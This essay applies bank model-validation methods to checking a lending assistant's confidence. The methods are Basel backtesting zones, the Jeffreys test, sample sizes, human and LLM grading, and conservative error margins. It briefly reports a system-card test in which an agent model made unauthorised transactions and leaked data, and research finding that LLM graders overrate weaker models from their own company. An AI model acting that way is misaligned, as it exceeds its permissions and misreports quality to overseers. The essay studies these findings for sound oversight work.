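Banks that trade securities estimate their value-at-risk (VaR), a loss they should exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the bank counts the days in the past year, about 250, on which its loss exceeded the estimate. These days are called exceptions, and an accurate model should produce 2.5 on average.

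The count also depends on luck. If the model is accurate and the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

$$P(X=k) = \binom{250}{k}\,0.01^{k}\,0.99^{250-k}$$

An accurate model will have five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years. A model whose VaR covers only 97% of days will have four or fewer in 12.8% of years. Rejecting every model with five or more exceptions would therefore fail many accurate models and pass many inaccurate ones. Changing the cutoff would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

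The Committee addressed this by defining three zones. A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and the supervisor normally does nothing. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone (called amber in current texts), a result that either a good or a bad model could produce. Ten or more put it in the red zone, which an accurate model would almost never reach.

The zone affects how much capital the bank must hold. Under the Basel Committee's current *Internal models approach*, the supervisor multiplies the model's capital figure by 1.50 in the green zone, by 1.70 rising to 1.92 through the yellow zone, and by 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. A bank that understates its risk can therefore end up with a multiplier a third higher. A day counts as an exception if the bank can't calculate the VaR or the day's result, so missing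 data can't improve the bank's score.

The bank also has to explain every exception. In the yellow zone, the 1996 text puts the burden on the bank to show that its model is sound. The Committee admitted that the test has limited power to tell good models from bad ones, but preferred it to relying on judgement alone.

### The Jeffreys test

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks. Under the ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024), these banks must report validation results for all their approved internal models of credit, market and counterparty risk. For default probabilities, the ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) specify the Jeffreys test, which calculates the probability that the true default rate is no higher than the bank's estimate.

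The test starts from a neutral belief about the true rate, a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½. This carries about as much information as a single borrower. If *D* of *N* borrowers then default, the belief becomes a Beta distribution with parameters *D* + ½ and *N* − *D* + ½. The p-value is the share of that distribution at or below the estimated PD:

$$p = \frac{\int_0^{\text{PD}} x^{D-1/2}(1-x)^{N-D-1/2}\,dx}{\int_0^{1} x^{D-1/2}(1-x)^{N-D-1/2}\,dx}$$

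Suppose a bank assigns 1,000 borrowers a probability of default (PD) of 2%, so it expects 20 defaults, but 28 occur. A one-sided binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.05. This means that if the true rate were 2% and defaults were independent, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing 28 or more. The bank runs the test on each rating grade as well as on the whole portfolio, because a PD that is too low in one grade can cancel out one that is too high in another.

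### Back-testing the lending assistant

Both tests need only a predicted rate and a count, so they transfer easily to language models. Suppose the credit policy team randomly samples 250 answers that the lending assistant has released and marks each right or wrong. The assistant's average confidence in these answers was 0.95, which implies an expected 12.5 errors, but the team finds 22.

If every answer really had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of 22 or more errors would be

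$$\sum_{k=22}^{250}\binom{250}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{250-k} \approx 0.0078$$

The Jeffreys test uses a Beta distribution with parameters 22.5 and 228.5 and gives a p-value of about 0.0055. Both calculations treat every answer as having the same confidence. The released answers actually have confidences from 0.90 to 1.00, so the expected spread of the count is slightly smaller and the evidence against the assistant is slightly stronger.

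The zones need new boundaries because the expected error rate is 5% instead of 1%. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives a rule for other sample sizes that also works for other error rates. The yellow zone starts at the smallest number of exceptions for which an accurate model has at least a 95% probability of producing that many or fewer. The red zone starts where that probability reaches 99.99%. For the assistant, the probability is 92.1% at 17 errors and 95.3% at 18, so the yellow zone starts at 18. The red zone starts at 27, where the probability first passes 99.99%.

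| Zone | Trading model: exceptions in 250 days, 1% expected | Assistant: errors in 250 answers, 5% expected |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 0 to 17 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 18 to 26 |
| Red | 10 or more | 27 or more |

The 22 errors put the assistant in the middle of the yellow zone. They are about as unlikely as seven exceptions from an accurate trading model, and a bank with seven exceptions would have a capital multiplier of 1.83.

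The assistant's confidence is almost certainly too high. A confidence of 0.95 implies a 5% error rate, but by the Jeffreys calculation there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 6% and 12%. The bank's release rule only requires 90% of answers to be right, and 91.2% of these were. If the team tests an error rate of 10% instead of 5%, the p-value is about 0.73 and the assistant passes. The bank could therefore reasonably keep releasing these answers without relying on the 0.95 figure. A budget for wrong loan decisions based on that figure would have been too small, since there were 76% more errors than it implied.

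Both tests detect only overconfidence. An assistant with a true error rate of 5% would make five or fewer errors in 250 answers only 1.3% of the time, so such a count would be good evidence that 95% confidence was too low. The traffic-light test would still show green. A one-sided test suits a supervisor worried about losses, but underconfidence also wastes a bank's expert time by sending good answers for unnecessary review.

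The bank could follow the ECB's practice with rating grades and test each confidence band separately, which would reveal errors that cancel out in the average. However, splitting 250 answers into five bands would leave only about 50 in each. Five independent tests at the 5% significance level would also produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time.

### How many answers the bank has to mark

A green result from 250 answers is weak evidence that the assistant's confidence is right. The assistant would still land in the green zone about 5% of the time if its true error rate were 10%, and 51% of the time if it were 7%.

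The number of answers needed to tell an error rate *p*₀ from a higher rate *p*₁ is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^{2}$$

A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching the problem has *z*_α = 1.645 and *z*_β = 0.842. With these values, the formula gives about 820 answers to tell a rate of 5% from 7%, about 150 to tell 5% from 10%, and about 3,100 to tell 5% from 6%.

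A difference of two percentage points matters because a bank that releases 10,000 answers a month would have 200 more wrong ones. The Basel Committee defended its own test on similar grounds. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a VaR that covers 99% of days is nearly 25% larger than one that covers 97%.

A trading desk gets a new outcome every day with almost no effort, but someone has to mark each of the assistant's answers. At ten minutes an answer, 820 answers take about 137 hours. Since calibration can change with the task and the model, the bank needs a new sample for each use of each version. Three uses and four versions a year would require 9,840 marked answers, or 1,640 hours, most of one expert's working year.

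Longer outputs make this impractical. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on investment research, grading a single report took each annotator tens of hours. At 20 hours per report, grading 820 reports would take one person eight or nine years of full-time work.

A bank can save work by writing an answer key for a fixed set of policy questions and reusing it for each version of the model. The key gets less useful over time, because the policy changes and developers will probably adjust their prompts to do well on questions they have seen. The bank would still need new questions from time to time, for the same reason that a back-test uses data from a period the developers did not use to build the model.

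The bank also has to set the sample size before it starts. If the team checks the count after every 50 answers and stops once the result looks good, the p-value is no longer valid. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes tests that remain valid whenever the user stops, and that use machine grades to choose which cases people should check. These tests suit a bank that marks a few answers every week.

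### Deciding whether an answer was right

If a borrower stops paying, the bank eventually finds out. Its records can be wrong, and the ECB has a category of "technical defaults" for customers who complied with their terms but whom the bank recorded as defaulting because of a data or payment error. A clerk can look up the correct answer in these cases, but whether a language model's answer about lending policy is right can be a matter of opinion.

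Experts disagree too often for their marks to easily confirm a 5% error rate. In *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, experts marked 925 written answers, and 84 of them (9%) needed a third expert because the first two disagreed. Disagreement can be greater on legal answers. *BenGER* (2026), which covers legal reasoning in German law, reports that the highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by 23.9 raw points on average.

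Markers agree much more when they have a reference answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two people marked a model's answers to legal questions using the official answer and the relevant documents. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.88. This suggests that answers to policy lookups with a clear rule are easier to mark consistently, and that the bank has reason to decide on the correct answer before anyone sees the assistant's.

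A few disputed answers can change the result. Suppose the lending division argues that five of the 22 errors were defensible readings of the policy. If the bank accepts this, the count falls to 17 and the assistant is in the green zone. Now suppose all 22 errors stand, but the team can't agree on five other answers. If the bank follows the Basel rule for missing data and counts them as errors, the total is 27 and the assistant is in the red zone. The bank should choose its rule for disputed answers before it sees the count, and someone who doesn't gain from the assistant's success should apply it.

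The bank also has to decide which outcome to measure. Basel's trading test has a similar problem because a bank's actual profit includes fees and trades made during the day, which a VaR estimate doesn't cover. The Committee therefore has banks count exceptions twice, once using actual results and once using the results they would have had with fixed positions, and take the larger number. Grading the assistant's text as released tests the confidence estimate. Counting loans that broke the policy measures the harm, but it misses the mistakes that loan officers caught, so it makes the confidence estimate look better than it is.

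### The answers nobody checks

The bank already has many marked answers, because the credit policy team reviews every answer with a confidence below 0.90. Using these answers for the back-test can give a misleading result.

In the earlier example of 200 answers, the team's records would show perfect calibration, because the answers it reviewed were right as often as their confidence implied. But the released answers contained twice as many errors as their confidence implied, and nobody would have learned this from the reviews.

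Lenders have a similar gap in their data, since they never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid. The assistant's gap is worse because the missing outcomes are for answers that staff actually use.

Complaints from loan officers can't replace checking outcomes. If officers notice and report one error in five, the 22 errors in the sample would have produced about four complaints, and the bank might conclude that the assistant was more accurate than its confidence implied.

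The bank can fix this by sending the experts a random sample of released answers, whatever their confidence. If the assistant releases 4,000 answers a month, marking one in 16 gives the 250 for the back-test. The sample should also include rare kinds of question. If a bank has no labels for question types, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest using software to group questions by meaning, then sampling from each group. The bank then has to weight the results by the size of each group, or the rare questions will distort the overall error rate.

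The ECB requires banks to report how many customers they left out of the test because their ratings were missing or outdated, and how many of those with outdated ratings defaulted. A bank could likewise report what share of the assistant's released answers anyone has checked, which is probably close to zero for many deployed systems.

### Errors that repeat

Both bank tests assume that outcomes are independent. This is doubtful even for loans, since a recession can cause many borrowers to default together. It is more doubtful for a language model, because a model that misreads a clause in the lending policy may misread it for everyone who asks.

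Suppose the 250 marked answers cover only 50 different questions, each asked by five officers, and the assistant gets each question either right all five times or wrong all five times. To reach 22 errors, it has to get at least five of the 50 questions wrong. If its true error rate is 5%, as its confidence implies, the chance of that is about 10%, compared with 0.8% when the answers are independent, so the same 22 errors are very weak evidence of a problem.

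In general, if answers come in groups of *m* and the correlation between errors within a group is *r*, then *n* answers are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the 250 answers are worth 83, and the bank would need about 2,460 answers to do the work of 820. It can avoid much of this by sampling different questions instead of repeated ones, but then it has to record how often each question comes up.

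The Basel Committee allowed for this problem in 1996. It accepted that a sudden change in markets could produce ten exceptions for the same reason, and that in such extraordinary circumstances only, a supervisor might respond differently than to ten separate failures. For a language model, shared causes are likely to be routine. If 15 of the assistant's 22 errors come from one misreading of the rule on rental income, the bank can rewrite that passage or block those questions, then draw a new sample. It shouldn't just remove the 15 errors from the count, because the next misreading will look different.

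A repeated error can also be hard to find. If a question type makes up 1% of what staff ask, a random sample of 250 answers has an 8% chance of containing none of that type. A bank that releases 10,000 answers a month and gets that type wrong every time gives out 100 wrong answers a month. If ten banks use the same model and have similar policies, there may be 1,000 wrong answers a month, and no bank can see the other banks' errors.

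Using a different provider's model only partly reduces the overlap in errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time; they would have done so 33% of the time by choosing at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

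*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures exaggerate how much the models share mistakes. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model, so two forecasters who always say 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

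The effect across firms could still be large. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were surely unsuitable, so not all of the difference is due to error. But an applicant whom one model misjudges would have less chance of finding a firm that judges them correctly, and the same could happen to a borrower.

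### Language models as graders

Because having people grade answers is the main cost, many developers use a second language model instead. Its reported agreement with human graders is often high, but that is weak evidence that it can measure a small error rate.

*QuArch* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the experts' consensus on 89.4% of verdicts, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. But if a grader disagrees with people on more than 10% of answers and the assistant is wrong on 5%, most of the errors the grader reports could be grading mistakes.

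*Beyond Case Law* reports figures that show how this happens. The grading model agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. People judged 72% of the answers correct, and the grader accepted 85% of those and rejected 97% of the wrong ones. Suppose the bank used a grader with the same two rates on an assistant that is right 95% of the time. The grader would reject 19% of the answers, mostly correct ones, and report about 48 errors in 250. That would put the assistant far into the red zone even though its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

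*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a grader's bias depends on how accurate the graded system is. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the grader accepts a right answer and *q*₀ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. If the true accuracy is *θ*, the share of answers it accepts is

$$s = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0), \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = \frac{s+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

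The grader makes the system look too good when the system's accuracy is low, because most of the grader's mistakes are then wrong answers that it accepts, and too bad when accuracy is high, because most are then right answers that it rejects. In the example, the formula turns the 81% acceptance rate back into 95%. But the bank has to estimate the grader's accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers from a sample that people have marked. If only 5% of the answers are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain about ten wrong ones from which to estimate *q*₀.

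The evidence closest to the lending assistant comes from *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tested a policy assistant for students. GPT-5.4 and human graders scored the assistant's answers from 0 to 2, using the same source passages. For correctness, GPT-5.4 gave an average score of 1.442 and the human graders gave 1.240, and agreement between them was low, with a kappa of only 0.144. They agreed more on whether the answers stuck to the source passages, with a kappa of 0.400. A bank could therefore trust a machine's check that an answer came from the policy more than its check that the answer was right.

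*EADC* (2026), a benchmark on legal compliance, is more encouraging. Its machine grades had a correlation of 0.82 with a human's grades and almost the same average. But the comparison covered only 36 answers, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.66 to 0.90. Some tasks are much harder for a grader. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted which of two chatbot replies people preferred and was right 68% of the time, with a correlation of just 0.18 with human preferences.

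A model that grades human writing reliably may not grade machine writing reliably. In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test of whether it could replace an expert grader on answers written by people, but failed it on answers written by language models. The correlation between its grades and the expert's for whether the result was correct fell from 0.76 to 0.62. The bank needs grades for machine-written answers, so it should test the grader on those.

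A grader that misreads the rental-income rule in the same way as the assistant will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grader's own company. The graders also understated the accuracy of models stronger than themselves.

Adding more graders helps little when they make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes in juries of Qwen3 models, and 0.66 to 0.71 in MiniMax juries. By the formula for grouped answers, a bank that paid for five graders would get the equivalent of 1.04 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and 1.34 at 0.68.

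### A few human grades and many machine grades

A bank doesn't have to choose between people and machines. It can have a model grade every answer, have people grade a random sample, and use the sample to correct the machine's average. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference. In its basic form,

$$\text{error rate} = \text{machine rate on all answers} + (\text{human rate} - \text{machine rate on the sample})$$

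Suppose a machine grader rejects 19% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200, it rejects 38 (19%), while human reviewers find 10 wrong (5%). The correction is 5% − 19%, or −14 points, so the estimated error rate for all 10,000 answers is 19% − 14 points, or 5%. The method works even if the grader is biased, because the sample measures the bias.

What the bank gains depends on *ρ*, the correlation between human and machine grades. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of human grades that the combination is worth. With *n* human grades and *N* answers in total, it is

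$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)}$$

In Arawjo's simulations, adding machine grades was as useful as having about 1.5 times as many human grades when *ρ*² was 0.4, and about 2.3 times as many when it was 0.6. The machine grader was not worth using when *ρ*² was below 0.2.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same relationship to plan a study. If *ρ*² is 0.70, then 65 human grades and 2,000 machine grades are as informative as 200 human grades alone. To match *n* human grades, a study needs at least *n*(1 − *ρ*²) human grades, or 60 in this case, however many machine grades it adds.

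These savings are smaller for an accurate assistant. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* had a *ρ*² of 0.57 when 28% of the answers were wrong. If only 5% were wrong and the grader accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones at the same rates, *ρ*² would fall to about 0.21, because most of the answers it rejected would be right. With 10,000 machine-graded answers, the bank would need about 370 human grades to match the precision of 820 human grades alone if *ρ*² were 0.57, but about 660 if it were 0.21. A grader that does very well on a test set with many errors may therefore save the bank only a fifth of the human grading.

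Kim suggests concentrating human grading on the kinds of answers where the machine is least reliable. In one example with two groups of 500 answers, *ρ*² is 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, and the cheapest design has people grade 33 answers from the first and 61 from the second. The gain over sampling both groups at the same rate is modest, at most 12.9% in the cases Kim examined.

Arawjo insists on the correction even when agreement is high. He simulated comparisons between equally good systems, using uncorrected machine grades. With right-or-wrong grades and a kappa of 0.81, which most researchers would consider excellent, the tests could still show a false difference about 37% of the time. With enough machine grades, a small bias towards one system can look like a real difference. This matters to a bank that compares two prompts or two versions of a model.

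The human sample has to be random, so the bank can't use the credit policy team's reviews of low-confidence answers for this purpose. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades for each system, and never fewer than 15. The bank also has to adjust the grader's prompt using separate answers, since a grader tuned on the sample would seem more accurate than it is. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), which is about financial applications, takes a similar view of machine graders and recommends sending cases of strong disagreement to an expert instead of averaging out the disagreement.

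### Where outcomes analysis works well

The Federal Reserve and other agencies say in their 2026 guidance that the right form of outcomes analysis depends partly on the available data. The data available for checking a language model's confidence vary much more from task to task than the data for checking bank models vary from one model to another.

| Task | What shows whether the answer was right | Cost of each outcome |
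|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether an applicant will send missing documents within a week | The documents arrive or they don't | Almost nothing, after a week |
| Calculating a debt ratio | A spreadsheet | Almost nothing, at once |
| Looking up a clear policy rule | An answer key or one expert | Minutes |
| Applying an ambiguous rule | Several experts, who may disagree | Perhaps an hour |
| Writing an investment report | Expert grading | Tens of hours |

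Predictions about events provide the best check on a model's confidence. The outcome becomes known whether or not anyone reviews the answer, for high-confidence and low-confidence predictions alike, and the person who wrote the prompt can't dispute it. A bank could run the Basel or Jeffreys test on these predictions much as it does on its own models, after allowing for events that share a cause.

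Calculations are just as easy to check, but if a spreadsheet can check every answer, the bank should probably use the spreadsheet and ignore the model's confidence. The confidence is more useful when the model reads figures from scanned payslips, and the bank can compare a random sample of those readings with verified income records.

Policy lookups are harder to check but manageable. With a clear policy, an answer key and a few hundred random checks, a bank can find out whether its assistant's 0.95 is roughly right, and as few as 150 checks can reveal a large error. It can't distinguish a 5% error rate from 6% without many more checks. On ambiguous questions, the experts may disagree by more than the error the bank wants to measure, in which case no sample will be large enough until the bank rewrites the rule. A bank will never have enough graded investment reports to test a confidence estimate,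 so someone has to check each report before the bank relies on it.

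## Stating a model's limits and allowing for error

In the earlier test, the lending assistant got 68 of 200 calculations wrong while stating a confidence of 0.90. The bank may be unable to fix this, because the language model belongs to its provider. The bank can still disclose the weakness and allow for it in the numbers it relies on.

### A record, a warning and a restriction

Disclosure can mean three things here. The validator can record the weakness with the evidence for it: the 68 errors, the date, the model version and the prompt. The software can warn the loan officer that the assistant's calculations are often wrong. Or the bank can stop the assistant from answering calculation questions.

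These measures protect the bank in different ways, though people often treat them as one duty. The record helps the next reviewer but not the officer, who will never open it. The warning helps only if she reads it and acts on it. The restriction doesn't depend on anyone reading anything, but the bank also loses the 132 calculations that were right.

In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies ask for all three but don't separate them this way. Sound validation identifies a model's limitations and errors, and documentation helps the bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. Users benefit from understanding the limitations and supplementing the model's output with other analysis. Restrictions come up mostly in the provision for models that a bank needs before validation is complete. That provision pairs a warning with controls such as limits on use.

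That provision probably describes most banks' position with a language model, since a provider can release a new version before the bank has marked 820 answers from the old one. But the agencies had in mind circumstances such as an urgent business need, and they set no deadline for finishing the validation. A bank that followed the provision with each new version could run an unvalidated model for years. The limit on use would then be its main protection, so the limit should be tight, such as policy lookups only. The record of permitted uses in the OCC examiner framework would be a natural place for it.

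### What providers publish

A bank's record of a model's weaknesses usually starts with the provider's system card or model card, which describes how the provider tested the model. These documents contain a lot about safety and capability, but little that would help a bank set a confidence threshold.

For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the reported one, and found "substantially fewer factual errors" than with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use, because every conversation in the test already contained a reported error. The result may help a bank choose between the two models, but it doesn't give the bank an error rate for its own questions,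 and neither measure concerns the model's confidence in its answers.

Another test in the same card is more useful to a deployer. OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted unintended outcomes. It ran the tests with and without a policy on when the model should stop and ask for approval. The policy cut Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. OpenAI designed these tests to be adversarial, so the rates won't match a bank's own. The results still give a bank reason to keep the approval policy for payments and find some other protection against leaks.

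Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports a test in which the model had to answer factual questions on 41 topics from memory and could decline to answer. Mythos 5.1 got a net score of 0.57, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. A model could get that score with 57% right, none wrong and 43% declined, or with 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Anthropic charts the actual shares and explains that Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Those shares matter much more to a bank than the net score. The card's contents list has no section on calibration.

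The card also reports a measure closer to the lending assistant's job, input hallucination, which covers misrepresenting the contents of files. Mythos 5.1 does this significantly less than earlier models. But the measure is a score on a scale of up to 10, averaged over about 4,100 simulated investigations, so a bank can't convert it into wrong answers per hundred.

Providers sometimes disclose problems with a model's confidence. Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. This warning is candid and gives a bank good reason to test the model's confidence, but it isn't a measure of how often the problem occurs.

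Google's notices are more general. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card warns of "some of the general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations". Google Cloud tells business users that its Gemini products may be overconfident in unusual situations that the training data doesn't represent well. Both statements are true of Gemini, and probably of any other language model on sale.

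A notice like this can't help a loan officer decide which answers to check, because it applies equally to all of them. If she used it as a confidence estimate, its AUROC would be 0.5. At best it lowers her trust in right and wrong answers by the same amount.

A deployer can act on a statement such as "In 300 randomly chosen answers about lending policy with a stated confidence of 0.90 or more, experts found 6 errors," because it specifies the task and the condition, and the sample size shows how far to trust the result. The statement should also name the model's settings, since these can affect the result. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the same GPT-5 model had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort and 0.117 at the standard level.

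Providers have a fair excuse for not publishing such a figure for lending policy, since they don't know the bank's documents or prompt, and calibration changes with both. The excuse is weaker for common tasks. For questions about a supplied document, for example, a provider could easily publish the share of wrong answers at each level of stated confidence. The bank would still have to do its own test, but it would know what to check first.

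### How people read a model's confidence

A warning to users helps only if they can use it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge a language model's answers from its text alone. Each of 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They didn't see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

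The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia. With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones:

| AUROC | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally thought the models more accurate than they were.

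In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. People were much more confident in an answer when the model sounded surer. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but didn't make them any better at spotting errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only a short statement of how sure the model was.

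Steyvers and colleagues then simulated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two already matched. People's calibration and discrimination improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better than the model, so recognising a doubtful answer didn't help them find the right one.

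These models are old, and the researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. People may read a more accurate model differently. The participants also weren't loan officers, but the loan officer is in a similar position because she doesn't know the policy she is asking the assistant about. If the screen shows "I am not sure", she needs someone to ask. The finding about length also suggests the easy precaution of keeping the assistant's explanations short and showing the policy paragraph next to them.

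All of this favours building the allowance for error into the number the software uses, so that it doesn't depend on how anyone reads a warning.

### Overlays and the margin of conservatism

The simplest such allowance is an overlay, an adjustment the bank makes to a model's output without changing the model itself. Suppose a large employer closes, but the PD model uses last year's data and still gives the employer's former staff a PD of 2%. The bank might add one percentage point for those borrowers until the model's data reflect the closure. In their 2026 guidance, the agencies list overlays among the responses to a model that no longer performs as expected, and they suggest using outcomes analysis to support any overlay on a vendor's model.

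The bank can do the same with a confidence estimate. If it rewrote the rule on rental income last week, it might subtract 0.10 from the assistant's confidence on questions about rent. An answer at 0.95 then falls to 0.85 and goes to the credit policy team. A small change in the overlay can have a large effect, because some models state the same few values repeatedly. If most answers have a confidence of exactly 0.95, increasing the overlay from 0.05 to 0.06 sends all of those answers to the team instead of releasing them.

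European supervisors have a more systematic method for default estimates. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for banks in the EU, set it out in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017). (LGD, or loss given default, is the share of a loan that the bank loses when the borrower defaults.) A bank that uses its own estimates to calculate capital first lists every known deficiency in them. It then corrects each one as far as it can, which may raise or lower the estimate, to reach its best estimate. Finally, it adds a margin of conservatism, which may only make the estimate more cautious.

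The margin is the sum of three parts. Category A covers faults in the data or method, such as missing default dates. Category B covers changed conditions, such as looser lending standards or a new law. Category C covers general estimation error, the uncertainty that remains because the bank has seen a limited number of borrowers. Categories A and B can be zero, and the bank can remove them once it has fixed the cause, but Category C must always be greater than zero.

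The table applies this to a PD model and to the lending assistant. The amounts for A and B are invented, and C is the distance from the best estimate to a one-sided 95% upper bound.

| | PD model | Lending assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 2.0% of borrowers default | 2.0% of released answers are wrong |
| A: data and method | Missing default dates: +0.2 points | Experts disagree about three answers: +1.0 |
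| B: changed conditions | Looser lending standards: +0.3 | New loan product in 5% of questions: +1.4 |
| C: estimation error | 20 defaults among 1,000 borrowers: +0.9 | 6 errors in 300 answers: +1.9 |
| Estimate with margin | 3.4% | 6.3% |

For the assistant, category A assumes that the three disputed answers, which the bank had counted as right, are wrong. Category B assumes that the assistant gets 30% of questions about the new product wrong, which adds 0.05 × (0.30 − 0.02), or 1.4 percentage points, to the error rate. If the bank's limit is 10% wrong answers, it can keep releasing the assistant's answers. If the limit is 5%, only the best estimate falls within it, and the cautious estimate exceeds it.

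More than two-thirds of the assistant's 6.3% is margin, which should worry the validator. The EBA wants banks to consider whether adjustments are large enough to distort the estimate, and it doesn't accept a margin as a substitute for fixing the cause. Here the bank could settle the three disputed answers and mark some questions about the new product, and both would be better than keeping the margin for years.

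The method is far from settled, even for loans. The EBA (2026) summarises EU law as requiring that "the less data an institution has, the more conservative it shall be". But banks calculate category C in very different ways, which makes their estimates hard to compare. The results can be counterintuitive or too conservative for portfolios where defaults are rare. The EBA is considering a standard method for C and an optional simpler one for A and B. An accurate assistant resembles a portfolio with few defaults, because its errors are also rare.

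### A conservative release rule

Before relying on the 0.90 threshold, a more cautious bank would check for errors in a random sample of the answers that pass it. The bank would then release such answers only if it was fairly sure that their error rate was within its limit.

Six errors in 300 answers is a rate of 2%. That is the best single guess, but the true rate is about as likely to be higher as lower. The bank can instead calculate an upper bound *U*, the error rate at which a sample this good would be just 5% likely. For *x* errors in *n* answers, it solves

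$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\,U^{k}(1-U)^{n-k} = 0.05$$

With *x* = 6 and *n* = 300, *U* is about 3.9%. If the bank releases 10,000 answers a month, it should plan for up to about 390 wrong ones, although its best guess is 200.

| Errors found | Observed rate | Upper bound | Wrong answers to plan for, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 2% | 9.1% | 910 |
| 6 in 300 | 2% | 3.9% | 390 |
| 60 in 3,000 | 2% | 2.5% | 250 |

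Even a perfect sample leaves some doubt. With no errors in 300 answers, the upper bound is 1.0%.

Treating an observed rate as exact is a common mistake in banking too. *The Estimation Risk and the IRB Supervisory Formula*, an EBA staff paper, proposes a correction to the formula that turns banks' own default estimates into capital requirements. The correction keeps the default rate from exceeding the level the bank prepared for more often than supervisors intend. If a bank planned for its language model to give wrong answers at the observed rate of 2%, it would have a similar problem, and about half the time it could expect more wrong answers than it had planned for.

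The cautious rule can reject an assistant whose true error rate is within the bank's limit. Suppose the limit is 3%. With 300 marked answers, the upper bound is below 3% only if there are three errors or fewer, and an assistant with a true error rate of 2% will pass just 15% of the time. With 3,000 marked answers it will pass about 97% of the time, but the marking takes 500 hours at ten minutes an answer. The bank has to decide whether the extra released answers are worth that much expert time.

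The bank can also defeat the rule by accident. If it tries thresholds of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and so on, and keeps the one with the best bound, that bound is partly the result of luck. The bank should choose the threshold on one set of marked answers and calculate the bound on another.

### Uses the margin doesn't cover

A critic could say that this precision addresses the wrong problem, because the main danger with a general language model comes from questions that nobody has asked yet. The upper bound accounts only for chance in drawing 300 answers from the questions that staff asked during the test.

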